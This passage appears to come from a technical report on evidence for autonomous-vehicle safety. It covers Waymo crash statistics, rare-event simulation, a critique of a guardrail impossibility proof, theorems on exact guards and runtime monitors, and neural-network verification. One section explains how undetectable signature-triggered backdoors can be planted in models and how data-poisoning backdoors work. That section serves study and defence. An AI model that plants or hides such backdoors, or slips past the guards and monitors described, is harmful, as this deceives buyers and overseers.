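However, the results varied widely by city. Police-reportable crashes were reduced by 76% in Phoenix and 35% in San Francisco, but in Austin the rate was 4% higher than for humans, though the sample there was small. The analysis is also not fully independent, because it uses the company's own mileage and crash reports. Other operators do not publish their driverless mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) instead compares the mix of crash types across all reporting companies, which does not require mileage but cannot show whether crashes are more or less frequent.

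The comparison is with the average for all drivers, including drunk, tired and distracted ones. A sober driver in a new car would be a tougher standard. Waymo cites an insurance study over 25 million miles that partly applied this standard by comparing Waymo with newer cars. Waymo's injury claims were 90% lower than those for cars from model years 2018 to 2021, and 92% lower than those for all cars.

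Some results rest on too little data to interpret. Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious crashes in Atlanta, but average human drivers would have had only about 1.9 such crashes over the same 8.6 million miles, and would have had none about 15% of the time. There were 9 head-on collisions with an airbag deployment against an expected 13, but the difference is not statistically significant. The record includes almost no driving in snow and too little on motorways for a comparison.

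In terms of the four questions, the property is a crash rate, the inputs are traffic in these cities during these years, and the object is the complete service, including the remote staff who advise cars in uncertain situations. The record is very strong evidence of fewer injuries under those conditions. It does not transfer to another company's VLA, which shares none of the software, sensors or remote staff.

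### When the software changes

The formulas so far assume a fixed system, but driving software keeps changing. Waymo pools the miles from all its releases and argues that splitting them would leave too little data for each. Vehicle safety researchers commonly pool data this way to estimate the effect a service has had so far, which is different from determining whether the current release is safe.

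Pooling crash data from different software releases can hide a bad one. If a new version doubled the rate of injury crashes over its first 13.6 million miles, 5% of the total, it would cause about nine extra crashes, and the overall reduction would slip from 82% to 81%. Engineers looking at that release alone would probably notice 18 injury crashes where they expected 9. They would have almost no chance of noticing a doubling in serious crashes, because at Waymo's past rate they would expect only 0.15 over this distance.

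Strictly, the old version's record implies nothing about the new one unless some assumption connects the two. The natural assumption is that the update made things no worse. If an assessor is 95% confident that the old version met the target and 90% confident that the new one is at least as good, then the confidence that the new version meets the target is at least

0.95 + 0.90 − 1 = 0.85.

Without further information, these two beliefs guarantee only 85%, and the figure falls quickly over a series of such updates. The second belief needs its own evidence, such as results from replaying old scenes through the new version. Waymo says it evaluates every new configuration before release under a separate safety framework, then uses the crash record to check that process.

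After a small patch to one module, most of the old evidence may still apply if engineers can show that the rest of the system behaves as before. But retraining a generative planner can change every parameter, so the new model may do better on average and still fail in a scene that the old one handled well.

### Simulating rare crashes

Simulation can produce many more miles before release, but simply copying ordinary traffic is wasteful. If a crash happens in one simulated drive in a million, engineers need about 100 million drives to estimate its probability to within 10%. Importance sampling makes the dangerous events more common and then corrects for having done so. Write P(x) for the probability of scene x in real traffic and Q(x) for its probability in the altered simulation. The estimate from n runs is

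crash probability ≈ (1/n) × the sum of P(xᵢ)/Q(xᵢ) over the runs that crash.

Suppose the car ahead brakes violently in one drive in 10,000, and the engineers raise this to one in two in simulation. Of 1,000 runs, 30 end in a crash, all after violent braking. Each crash gets a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002, so the estimated crash rate is 30 × 0.0002 / 1,000, or 6 in a million drives. Ordinary sampling would produce an average of one crash in about 167,000 runs.

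Feng, Sun and colleagues did this on a much larger scale in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023). They used data from real traffic to train simulated cars to choose when to make a dangerous manoeuvre. They left uneventful driving out of the training and joined up the critical moments, because the useful signal would otherwise have been lost among millions of harmless seconds. They then tested a real automated car on physical tracks, with the simulated cars added around it through augmented reality. The method made the evaluation 1,000 to 100,000 times faster. If the same speed-up applied to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, 2,750 to 275,000 miles would be enough.

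The method is unbiased only relative to the researchers' model of traffic. If real drivers cut in twice as often as the model assumes, the crashes that follow from cutting in should count twice as much. A worse problem arises if the altered simulation almost never produces some kind of dangerous scene. The estimate will then usually be too low, and the runs may not reveal the error.

Adaptive stress testing uses a learning algorithm to control disturbances in the simulation, such as sensor noise or a pedestrian's movements, and to search for the most probable sequence that ends in a failure. Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues introduced it in 2015 for an aircraft collision avoidance system. It gives engineers a specific failure to study and the likelihood of that sequence under the model, but not the total probability of failure. As with a failed search for attacks, finding no crash does not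 prove that none is possible.

### When the simulator is a generative model

In a conventional simulator, engineers write the physics and the behaviour of other traffic by hand. A world model, such as Waymo's, learns them from data. It can show far more variety, but its mistakes then enter the safety estimate. Let δ be the largest difference between the real and the simulated probability of any event during a drive. Then

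P(crash in reality) ≤ P(crash in simulation) + δ.

If the simulation gives one crash in a million drives and δ could be as large as one in a thousand, the result guarantees only a crash rate below about one in a thousand. Running more simulated drives reduces the random error in the simulated crash rate but does not reduce δ. To show from real driving alone that δ is below one in a million, engineers would need millions of real drives, which the simulation was meant to avoid.

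Some of these errors are particularly likely in generated worlds. The world model's training data include few real examples of the rare scenes that engineers most want to simulate. The model may make other drivers too polite, or leave a faint visual flaw around every generated pedestrian that helps the driving software detect them. If developers trained the planner and the world model on the same recordings, the simulation may leave out the same kinds of event that were missing from the planner's training. A search for failures can also find flaws in the simulator instead of the car.

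A text prompt for a driving scene does not specify how likely that scene is on real roads. Testing a car in a thousand generated scenes with an elephant on the road can show that it handles elephants badly, but estimating a crash rate per mile also requires outside evidence of how often cars encounter elephants.

The simulator itself needs validation. Engineers can recreate recorded drives and check whether the software makes the same decisions on generated sensor data as on the real data. They can also stage the same scenes on a test track and in the simulator. If the results agree in all of 300 independent pairs of runs, the zero-failure bound puts the rate of disagreement below 1% for scenes drawn from the same source. Engineers can also compare the predicted rate of minor collisions with the real one. These checks work best for common events, and extending their results to fatal crashes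 remains an assumption.

Reconstructing real crashes avoids part of the difficulty because the scenes did happen. Waymo's researchers simulated fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, with the Waymo software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the one who had to respond. This method provides good evidence about the mistakes humans make, but by design it leaves out crashes that only a machine would cause, such as one that begins with a misread sign.

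### Attacks that nobody has tried yet

Let a be the share of miles on which someone attacks the car, r₀ the crash rate on ordinary miles and r₁ the rate on attacked ones. The fleet's record measures the mixture

(1 − a) × r₀ + a × r₁.

If a has been close to zero, the record is compatible with any value of r₁, including a crash every time. Waymo's cars have about 0.67 injury crashes per million miles. Suppose there is an attack that always causes an injury crash, but nobody used it during the 271 million miles on record. The record would look exactly as it does now. If people then staged the attack on one mile in a million, the rate would rise to about 1.67 injury crashes per million miles.

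The driving record includes any pranks and tampering that have already happened on these streets. If a type of attack is common and has caused few crashes, that is evidence that the cars resist it. But attacks change when someone publishes a method that works, and every car with the same software becomes vulnerable on the same day. Analyses of accident statistics usually assume that cars crash roughly independently of one another, which is not true when the same exploit works on many cars at once.

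Rare-event simulation has the same limitation if its scene probabilities come from ordinary traffic. Importance sampling gives a rare scene a small weight, which is no longer valid if an attacker can stage that scene at will.

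## Proofs that some guarantees are impossible

Attack tests and driving records cannot rule out a dangerous input that nobody has tried. Some mathematical results are supposed to show that such an input must exist, or that no inspection could find it. The best-known recent example is *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2026), published in the magazine *IEEE Security & Privacy*. Apostol Vassilev is a senior scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which announced in June that, according to the proof, no finite set of guardrails is "universally robust against adversarial prompts". Help Net Security repeated the claim in *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt*.

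The paper contains a valid theorem, but the theorem doesn't support the paper's claim about guardrails, which would mean that no finite stack of them could fully protect a language model in a vehicle.

### What Vassilev proves

In the preprint, Vassilev (2025) starts from an idealised AI system that accepts prompts of any length and has unlimited computing power. A policy Π determines which prompts the system processes and which it blocks, and Γ is the set of blocked prompts. A checker is a program C(T, p) that returns 1 exactly when the statement T is true and p is a valid proof of it. Vassilev treats guardrails of every kind as checkers. The main theorem is that for every checker, some true statement T about Γ exists such that no p makes C(T, p) return 1. The proof has four steps.

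1. Γ is infinite. If it had a longest prompt, someone could put a harmless sentence about the weather in front of it and get a longer prompt that also belongs in Γ.
2. Choose a number n. For each prompt x in Γ, let Tₙ(x) be the statement "every program that outputs x is longer than n bits". Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt, so Tₙ(x) is true for infinitely many prompts.
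3. Write a search program that goes through the prompts in Γ and all possible proofs, shortest first. When the checker accepts a proof of Tₙ(x) for some x, the program outputs that x and stops. Its length is a fixed number of bits c, plus about log₂ n bits to store n.
4. Choose n much larger than c + log₂ n. If the search ever stopped, a short program would have output a prompt that, by the proof just accepted, no short program can output. The checker accepts only true statements, so the search never stops, and the checker never verifies any of the infinitely many truths from step 2.

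For example, if c is 10,000 bits and n is a million, which takes 20 bits to store, the search program is 10,020 bits long. But it would have to output a prompt that needs more than a million bits.

This argument is essentially Gregory Chaitin's 1974 version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that no finite set of rules can prove every mathematical truth. Step 3 is flawed as written, because a program that searches Γ must be able to tell blocked prompts from acceptable ones, which is what a perfect guardrail would do. Searching all prompts instead of Γ fixes the flaw.

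### Why the claim about guardrails does not follow

The theorem does not support Vassilev's conclusion that "there are adversarial prompts that will evade any policy". The truths that the checker cannot verify are about how long a program must be to output a prompt, and a filter can block a prompt without that information. For example, suppose a policy forbids exactly the prompts that contain the word "bomb". There are infinitely many such prompts and the theorem applies to them, but a few lines of code can block them all.

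The proof also uses only prompts from Γ, which Vassilev defines as the prompts that the policy "deems unacceptable and blocks", so none of them gets through. To prove the claim, Vassilev would have to show that a harmful prompt exists outside Γ.

A system that refuses every prompt shows the gap. Γ then contains all prompts and every step of the proof works, yet no prompt evades the policy. Vassilev's definition of alignment excludes this system, because an aligned system must process acceptable prompts. Vassilev also limits the results to systems that contain undesirable information which someone might extract, and this excludes a roadside sign that can show only five fixed messages. Both conditions are sensible, but no step of the proof uses either. Without the requirement to process acceptable prompts, the system that refuses everything is a counterexample to the claim.

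Vassilev gives a second theorem for real systems, whose context window (the most text a model can process at once) is finite. Even the argument about program length fails for these systems. A program can output any prompt by containing a copy of it, so once n is somewhat larger than the longest possible prompt, Tₙ(x) is false for every x. Only finitely many statements of this form are therefore true, and a checker could in principle store them all in a list. Vassilev counts the case in which Tₙ(x) is always false as satisfying the theorem, even though, by the theorem, there should be a truth that the checker cannot verify.

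No critique of the proof seems to have been published yet. Vassilev recommends continuing to search for new attacks, updating the guardrails when one is found, and limiting the damage from those that succeed. This advice is sound whether or not the proof holds. The adaptive attacks that broke most of the 12 defences in Nasr and colleagues' study are a better reason to follow it than the theorem is.

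### When a perfect guard can exist

Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, prove a result that does apply to guardrails. They call a guard sound if it blocks every forbidden output, permissive if it passes every permitted output, and exact if it does both. A guard can be sound simply by blocking everything, so the difficulty is in being exact.

If the model can produce every finite string of text, then an exact guard exists if and only if the policy is decidable, meaning that some program can always determine in finite time whether a given output is forbidden. If such a program exists, it can serve as the guard. Conversely, if an exact guard exists, a program can decide whether any string is forbidden by searching for a prompt that makes the model produce it and checking whether the guard blocks it.

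Some policies are undecidable. For example, if a model writes software for a vehicle, no guard can block exactly the programs that would disable the brakes. For any program M, we can write a new program that runs M and then disables the brakes. The new program is harmful only if M eventually finishes, so the guard would have to determine whether M finishes. Alan Turing proved that no program can do this for every M. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for AI agents and correctly adds that no finite blacklist can cover an infinite set of dangerous programs. However, a finite rule can cover infinitely many cases, as the "bomb" filter does.

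In the brake example, if the guard can act while the program runs, it no longer has to predict what the program will do. A monitor that sees every command and can stop it only has to refuse the command that disables the brakes. Amer and colleagues prove that such a monitor is exact for any explicit list of harmful actions.

Undecidability also disappears when the set of possible inputs is finite, as it is for camera images of a fixed size and prompts of limited length. For any precise rule about these inputs, a table of correct answers exists in principle. Nobody could fill in or store such a table, so the obstacle is the amount of computation, which a proof shorter than the table may avoid.

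The theorem still allows guards that rarely err, even where no exact guard exists. Amer and colleagues prove that for any probability distribution over outputs and any small δ, some guard blocks every forbidden output and wrongly blocks a permitted one with probability below δ, though no single method can construct all of these guards. Attackers don't follow that distribution, however. If they account for a share α of uses, succeed with probability σ, and cause a loss of at least λ with each success, the expected loss per use is at least α × σ × λ. With one attack in 10,000 uses, a 90% success rate and a loss of $100,000 per success, the expected loss is $9 per use, however rarely the guard errs on ordinary traffic.

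### Backdoors that inspection cannot find

The theorems so far concern a guard around a model, but others concern the model itself when the buyer doesn't trust the supplier. A backdoor is a hidden mechanism that changes a model's output when the input contains a secret trigger. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a dishonest supplier who trains a classifier and keeps a secret key. With the key, the supplier can slightly change any input to get a different output. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the tampered model from an honestly trained one. "Efficient" here means its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size.

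The first construction works for any model, but it hides the backdoor only from a buyer who can query the model without looking inside. It uses digital signatures, which also authenticate V2X messages. The tampered model checks whether small details of the input encode a valid signature. If they do, it gives the output the supplier chose, and otherwise it behaves exactly like the original. The buyer would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the two models differ. The proof assumes that secure signature schemes exist, as most of internet security does. Under that assumption, a buyer could run billions of tests without detecting the backdoor.

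A buyer who can read the weights might notice the signature check. The second construction hides the backdoor even from someone who has the weights, the training data and the random numbers used in training. The supplier runs the normal training algorithm on the normal data but replaces the random numbers with ones that contain a hidden pattern. Goldwasser and colleagues prove this for two simple types of model:

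| Model | Problem that must be hard to solve |
|---|---|
| Random Fourier features, which pass the data through fixed random waves and train only the last layer | Continuous Learning With Errors, whose hardness follows from that of certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) |
| A network with one hidden layer of random units | Sparse PCA, linked to finding a fully connected group hidden in a random graph |

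Nobody has proved that these problems are hard, although many researchers have tried and failed to solve them efficiently. Both models are also far simpler than a VLA with billions of parameters, so the second construction does not show that an attacker could hide a backdoor in a VLA from someone who has its weights.

How an attacker would deliver the trigger also matters. A text field in a V2X message would carry an exact signature unchanged, but a roadside sign could hardly place one in the faintest details of an image, because the camera adds its own noise.

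Goldwasser and colleagues call their result a significant obstacle to certifying robustness. If perfectly robust classifiers have undetectably backdoored copies in which every input has a nearby trigger, any efficient inspection that always rejects the copies must also reject nearly all of the robust originals. Certificates can still be useful, because a valid proof that the output is the same for every input in a set S rules out any trigger in S that changes the output, whoever trained the network. The supplier may have to train the network specifically to make such a proof feasible.

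Buyers could also supply the random numbers for training themselves and demand a cryptographic proof that the supplier ran the agreed algorithm. This takes considerably more computing than training alone, and it helps only buyers who already know which algorithm to ask for. Training the model a little further may not remove the signature-based backdoor. Adding random noise to each input can disable a trigger if the buyer knows a limit on how much the trigger changes the input.

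An attacker who can only tamper with training data is in a weaker position. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that a backdoor cannot have this kind of cryptographic protection if its rule enters training only through the labels of poisoned examples. If training on those examples can teach the model the rule, a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training and recover it. Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters were consistent with the theory. Attacker and defender both succeeded when the secret rule was easy, and both did no better than chance when it was cryptographically hard. However, the defender needs examples of triggered inputs, which a carmaker may not have until after an attack.

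### From pixels to pedestrians

Even a trustworthy model with a valid proof leaves a gap. "Do not hit a pedestrian" is a requirement about people and vehicles, while the network receives only an image. Write s for the state of the world and g(s) for the image that the camera records. A proof about the network might establish that

f(x) = "brake" for every image x in S.

This protects a pedestrian only if every state s in which someone is in danger produces an image g(s) in S, and braking then prevents the collision. Analyzing the network alone cannot prove either condition, because neither is about the network.

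The first condition is hard even to write down. If S contains only small changes to a few reference photographs, it excludes nearly every real street scene. The natural choice for S, all images that show a pedestrian in danger, requires a precise test for those images. Such a test would already be a perfect detector of endangered pedestrians, so engineers would hardly need the network.

Sometimes no network can guarantee both safe and practical driving. Suppose a child is standing behind a parked van, completely hidden from the camera. The image is the same as it would be without the child, so a network that sees only this image must respond the same way to both situations. It could brake for every parked van, but then the car would barely move through a city. Better training doesn't help, because the image doesn't show whether a child is there.

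The second condition depends on physics and on what pedestrians do. At 50 km/h, with half a second before the brakes act and a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared, a car needs about 21 metres to stop. If the child steps out 10 metres ahead, the car cannot stop in time even with perfect perception. It would have to be travelling at about 32 km/h or less to stop in time. A provable requirement must therefore include assumptions about where people may appear and how fast they move.

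Engineers can measure how often the links between image and world hold. Suppose they check 3,000 independent encounters with pedestrians, and in every one the image lies in S and braking would work. By the zero-failure bound, the links could still fail in up to 0.1% of encounters. The proof about the network has no error rate, but the claim about pedestrians is now statistical and covers only encounters like those in the sample.

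This problem is unrelated to undecidability. Amer and colleagues make the related point that enforcing a rule exactly doesn't show that the rule captures safety. A monitor could enforce a 30 km/h limit perfectly while the car drives into someone at 25 km/h.

### Claims that remain provable

The impossibility results rule out guarantees about open-ended behaviour or about every possible model. Each of the broad claims below has a narrower version that none of these theorems rules out, although some of these versions may be hard to prove.

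| Sweeping claim | What stands in the way | Narrower claim |
|---|---|---|
| The guard blocks all harmful programs and no harmless ones | Undecidable for unrestricted programs | No program can send the command that disables the brakes, if every command passes through the monitor |
| Inspection shows that this purchased network has no backdoor | An efficient inspection may be unable to tell | No change of up to two brightness levels per pixel alters the output for this image |
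| The car never hits a pedestrian | Some pedestrians are hidden, and some step out too late | The car can stop before reaching any pedestrian, if it detects them at 25 metres, they stay on their present course and the brakes perform as specified |

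## Mathematical verification of driving networks

Software called a verifier can sometimes prove a claim about a network's output for every image whose pixels are all within two brightness levels of a given photograph, a set too large to test image by image. A trained network is a long chain of multiplications, additions and simple non-linear functions, and the verifier carries out this arithmetic on whole ranges of numbers at once.

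### Interval bounds on a two-neuron network

The simplest method, interval bound propagation, tracks a lower and an upper limit for every number in the network. Consider a toy steering network with a single input x, the brightness of the road relative to normal, which can lie anywhere between −2 and 2. Two neurons process x, and the output y is the steering angle in degrees:

h₁ = max(0, x + 1)

h₂ = max(0, x − 1)

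y = h₁ − h₂

The function max(0, z), known as a ReLU, turns negative numbers into zero. A neuron is "off" when its output is zero and "on" otherwise. Suppose we want to prove that y never exceeds 2.1 degrees.

Since x lies between −2 and 2, x + 1 lies between −1 and 3, so h₁ lies between 0 and 3. In the same way, x − 1 lies between −3 and 1, so h₂ lies between 0 and 1. The upper limit for y combines the largest h₁ with the smallest h₂, and the lower limit does the reverse:

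−1 ≤ y ≤ 3.

These bounds are correct, but they are too loose to prove the limit of 2.1. The true range of y is 0 to 2. For y to reach 3, h₁ would have to be 3 and h₂ would have to be 0, but h₁ is 3 only at x = 2, and h₂ is 0 only when x is at most 1. Interval propagation misses this conflict because it treats the two neurons as if they had separate inputs. In a deep network, the same error occurs at every layer, and each layer starts from ranges that are already too wide.

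### Straight lines and smaller pieces

Linear relaxation gives tighter bounds because it keeps track of how each neuron depends on x. It encloses the bent ReLU function between two straight lines. For h₁, the upper line joins the two ends of the range, which gives h₁ ≤ 0.75(x + 2). For h₂, any line a(x − 1) with a slope a between 0 and 1 is a valid lower limit, and 0.75 is the best choice here. Subtracting one from the other gives

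y ≤ 0.75(x + 2) − 0.75(x − 1) = 2.25.

The x cancels out, which could not happen with plain intervals. A similar calculation gives y ≥ −0.25. The bounds are now much closer to the true range, but the upper bound, 2.25, is still above 2.1.

Branch-and-bound closes the gap by splitting the problem into pieces:

- If x is between −2 and 0, then x − 1 is negative and h₂ is exactly 0. Since h₁ is at most 1, y is at most 1.
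- If x is between 0 and 2, then x + 1 is positive and h₁ is exactly x + 1. Since h₂ is at least x − 1, y is at most (x + 1) − (x − 1) = 2.

One split therefore proves the property. Intervals alone would still give an upper limit of 3 on the second piece.

CROWN, a widely used algorithm, applies linear relaxation to networks with many layers. α-CROWN refines it by searching for the best slopes, such as the 0.75 above, and β-CROWN adds splits based on whether individual neurons are on or off. The tool α,β-CROWN combines these methods and came first in an annual contest between verifiers, as Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*.

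### Exact solvers and unknown answers

Marabou, another verifier, treats every ReLU as either on or off. Once each ReLU is fixed in one of these states, the network is linear, and standard methods can find its exact maximum. The toy network has four combinations. With both neurons off, y is 0. With only h₁ on, y is x + 1, which is at most 2. With both on, y is always 2. The last combination, with only h₂ on, is impossible because x would have to be below −1 and above 1 at once. The maximum is therefore exactly 2.

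A network with n neurons has 2ⁿ combinations of active and inactive neurons. A very small steering network with 5,152 neurons has more than 10¹⁵⁵⁰. Exact solvers avoid checking most of these combinations by ruling out large groups at a time, but the run time can still become impractically long.

A verifier is sound if every property it reports as proved is true. It is complete if, given enough time, it always either proves the property or finds a counterexample. Interval propagation is sound but incomplete, so for the limit of 2.1 degrees it would return "unknown" even though the property is true. If the limit were 1.9 degrees, a complete verifier would find a counterexample such as x = 1.5, where y is 2. Complete verifiers also return "unknown" when they run out of time. The share of properties that a sound verifier proves is therefore a lower bound on the share that are true.

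Most of these tools search for a violation of the property, so their output can be confusing. "Unsatisfiable" (UNSAT) means no violation exists and the property holds, while "satisfiable" (SAT) means the tool has found a violation. VNN-COMP awards 10 points for a correct answer of either kind, gives none for "unknown" and deducts 150 for a wrong answer.

Verifiers sometimes give wrong answers, partly because computers round numbers while the proofs usually assume exact arithmetic. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (Le and Cao, 2026) cites a set of test problems designed to expose rounding errors, on which 3% of the verifiers' verdicts were incorrect. It also cites a method for building networks that exploit weaknesses in incomplete verifiers, which matters if the buyer doesn't trust the supplier. The car's chip may also round numbers differently from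 the workstation that ran the proof.

### Steering in fog, at night and in low sun

*Testing Between the Test Cases* (Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher, 2026) applied CROWN to four small networks that steer a car in the CARLA simulator. They had between 5,152 and 101,888 ReLU neurons. Each network turned a cropped camera image into a steering command, while a conventional controller held the speed at 20 miles per hour. Two networks drove on a highway and two on an arterial road with tighter corners. For each road, one network was trained only in clear conditions and the other was also trained in fog, at night and in low sun.

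The simulator can produce a clear and a degraded image from exactly the same position. Ghalan and colleagues defined the input set as all the blends between the two:

image(s) = clear + s × (degraded − clear), for every s from 0 to 1.

Every pixel then depends on the single number s, which makes verification far easier than if thousands of pixels could vary separately. The verifier divided the range of s into 16 pieces at each position on the road, and the arterial had 133 positions. Verifying one network in one condition took a few minutes on a single graphics processor.

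The property concerns the steering error that the degraded image causes, compared with the same network's output for the clear image. The car had 0.668 metres of room on either side. At speed v and with wheelbase L, a constant steering error Δ (in radians) moves the car sideways by about

v²T²Δ / (2L)

after T seconds. With T set to 1.85 seconds, an error of 0.84 degrees uses up all the room. The network passes if its steering error, averaged over the lap, stays within this limit for every possible choice of s at every position. Ghalan and colleagues chose the value of T to match the point at which cars began to leave the lane in the highway simulations. The step from steering error to lane keeping is therefore an empirical estimate, although every highway verdict would survive a moderately different value.

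| Road and training | Fog | Night | Low sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, clear only | Proved; stayed in lane | Not proved; left lane | Not proved; left lane |
| Highway, all conditions | Proved; stayed in lane | Proved; stayed in lane | Proved; stayed in lane |
| Arterial, clear only | Not proved; left lane | Not proved; left lane | Not proved; left lane |
| Arterial, all conditions | Not proved; stayed in lane | Not proved; stayed in lane | Proved; stayed in lane |

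The verifier proved the property in five of the twelve cases, and the car stayed in its lane in all five, but in the arterial case with low sun the car used all 2.19 feet (0.668 metres) available.

In the two cases where the car drove well without a proof, Ghalan and colleagues found specific sequences of fog or darkness that pushed the average error past the limit, so loose bounds do not explain the missing proofs. The strength of the fog or darkness differed at each position in these sequences, and no single strength along the whole road exceeded the limit. Real fog can be patchy, but it would have to vary in a particular way to have this effect.

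Averaging over a whole lap is a serious weakness of the criterion. Suppose the error were 20 times the limit at two neighbouring positions on the arterial, about 1.6 seconds of driving apart, and zero at the other 131. The car would leave the road, but the network would pass because its average error would be 40/133, or about 0.3, times the limit. Ghalan and colleagues tried using the worst single frame instead, but this rejected networks that drove well. An average over a few seconds might be a better compromise.

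Their results also suggest that the lap average misses real failures. For the arterial network trained only in clear conditions, the average error was 0.69 times the limit in full fog and 0.37 times in full low sun. It peaked between the tested conditions, at 1.01 times the limit for 41% fog and 1.87 times for 60% low sun. The car left its lane at full strength, where the average error was within the limit, so the peaks at other strengths can't explain why it left, although Ghalan and colleagues say they do. They have not yet driven the car at the intermediate strengths.

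It is also unclear how realistic the blends are. A mixture of a clear image and a night image may not match what a camera records at dusk. Ghalan and colleagues rejected a mathematical fog model for a related reason. Its images looked fairly similar to the simulator's fog, but the network reacted to them much more strongly.

### A parking agent and a weaker guarantee

In *Robustness Verification of a Reinforcement Learning-based Agent for Automated Car Parking*, Bellotti, Berta and colleagues applied Marabou to a network that parks a simulated Audi. The network receives 61 lidar distances and some vehicle signals at five successive moments, and it controls the throttle, brake, steering and direction of travel. Bellotti and colleagues chose three scenes with a risk of collision and defined two forbidden combinations of outputs for each. Marabou returned UNSAT for all six.

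This perfect score covers very little, because the input set for each scene was a single recorded moment. Running the network once on that input would have given the same information. Bellotti and colleagues leave proofs over ranges of inputs to future work.

They did study sensor noise, but by running the network 1,000 times at each noise level. Although Marabou checked each run, this is a test, like those for attacks. With one type of noise, the network selected a forbidden hard acceleration to the left in 11% of cases. At high noise levels, the car often stayed still, which would leave time to hand control back to the driver.

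The choice of forbidden outputs also left gaps. In one scene, the agent must not reverse into the car behind it. The two constraints exclude throttle values from 0.05 to 0.5 and values of at least 0.75 when combined with almost no braking, so reversing at a throttle of 0.6 would violate neither.

Lami and Merola (2025), in *Verifying robustness of neural networks in vision-based end-to-end autonomous driving*, consider image changes too small for people to notice. Their framework gives probabilistic guarantees about how driving networks behave, which are weaker than a proof for every image in a set. Ghalan and colleagues point out that the framework also leaves large changes, such as a drop in daylight, unresolved.

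### Using a generator to describe the images

Verifiers usually allow each pixel to change independently by a small amount. An allowance large enough to turn day into night would also include countless images of coloured static that no camera would record. The verifier would have to prove the property for all of them, and would probably fail.

Researchers have found several ways to define more useful input sets. *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing* (2024) varies noise, brightness and contrast. A network that tolerates a large disturbance also tolerates any smaller one in the same family, and using this fact cut calls to the verifier by nearly 60%. *Interval Image Abstraction for Verification of Camera-Based Autonomous Systems* (Habeeb, D'Souza and colleagues) starts from a known three-dimensional scene and computes the range of values each pixel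 can take as the camera moves through a region. This requires a complete model of the scene, which is rarely available for public roads.

A generative model can learn the link between scene and image from data instead. One of the VNN-COMP problems uses a generator G that draws the view of a vehicle ahead. Its inputs are the distance d to the vehicle and four numbers z that control the surroundings. A second network D estimates the distance from the image. The verifier joins the two networks and tries to prove that

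|D(G(d, z)) − d| ≤ ε for every d and z in a given range,

where ε is the largest acceptable error. The joined network has only five inputs, however many pixels lie in between. A generator that had learned about weather could take the density of fog as another input, and the same method would cover a range of positions and weather together.

The proof then covers every image G generates for those inputs. It covers the real road only if every real image in these conditions is among them, or at least produces the same output from D. If G never learned to generate motorcycles, the proof doesn't apply to them. It also doesn't apply to the printed patterns that fooled driving models in Fernandez and colleagues' tests, unless somebody deliberately trained G on such patterns.

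The ranges of z need to be wide enough that the set doesn't exclude real scenes, but if they are too wide, the set contains strange images that make the proof harder or impossible.

### From one frame to a closed loop

A proof about a single image doesn't show that the car will stop in time, because each command changes the car's position and therefore its next image. In *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) analyse the whole loop of image, command and movement for a simulated car approaching a stationary vehicle. They replace the camera with a small learned world model that draws a 96-by-96 image from the car's speed and its distance to the vehicle. Unlike Waymo's world model, theirs doesn't predict movement, which is calculated with ordinary equations of physics.

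Reachability analysis computes a set that contains every state the car could reach:

1. Start with a range of states, for example a distance of 6 to 8 metres and a speed of 6 to 6.4 metres per second.
2. Bound the images that the world model could draw for these states, and the brake commands that the controller could give in response.
3. Use the equations of motion to find a new range that contains every possible next state.
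4. Repeat this for 20 steps, or two seconds, and check that none of the ranges includes a collision.

After the first step of 0.1 seconds, the distance lies between 5.36 and 7.4 metres. If the bounds in step 2 allow any deceleration from 4 to 10 metres per second squared, the new speed lies between 5 and 6 metres per second. The uncertainty in speed grows from 0.4 to 1 metre per second. The next set of possible images is therefore more varied, which tends to widen the range of brake commands again. Some of this growth is real, but some comes from loose bounds, whose effect accumulates over successive steps.

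Geng and colleagues compared four ways of bounding the networks in the braking problem. They measured the width of the resulting bounds on the safety margin, averaged over ten starting ranges.

| Method | Width of the bounds | Time per starting range |
|---|---|---|
| Interval propagation | 1.96 | 0.13 seconds |
| A fast linear relaxation | 0.62 | 1.9 seconds |
| CROWN | 0.23 | 98 seconds |
| Star sets, which follow the shape of the possible outputs more closely | 0.21 | 149 seconds |

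Splitting the starting range into smaller cells requires thousands of such calculations, so Geng and colleagues used the fast linear relaxation. Their method uses quick simulations to learn where to split. The car had to avoid a collision and end up within 3.5 metres of the other vehicle. After 800 seconds, the verifier had proved cells covering about 44% of the starting set either safe or in violation of the requirement, leaving 56% unknown. The next best method left 61% unknown, and interval propagation left 89%.

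The controller and the world model are tiny, with about 68,000 parameters between them, judging by their layer sizes. They are also deterministic. Earlier generators used random numbers to vary their images, but Geng and colleagues removed this randomness because it made the bounds much wider. Large world models produce varied scenes mainly because they use random numbers, so there is some tension between realism and ease of proof.

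Geng and colleagues state that their certificates hold only for the loop that includes the world model. In a comparison from 20 starting states, braking trajectories with generated images differed from those with recorded images by an average of 4.45% of the range of possible states, but the worst-case difference could be much larger.

If the controller's command for a real image never differed from its command for the generated image by more than some amount η, the verifier could widen every range of commands by η, and the proof would hold for the real camera too. Nobody can prove such a limit for all real images, but engineers can estimate how often it fails, as they can for the links between images and pedestrians. Even a failure rate of 0.1% per frame could mean a 2% chance of at least one failure over 20 frames. *QuantiVA* (Li, Qin and colleagues, 2025) also combines proof with probability.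 It builds a simpler model of a driving system in a specified traffic scenario, and the properties proved about this model apply to the original system with a probabilistic guarantee.

### How the largest provable networks compare with driving models

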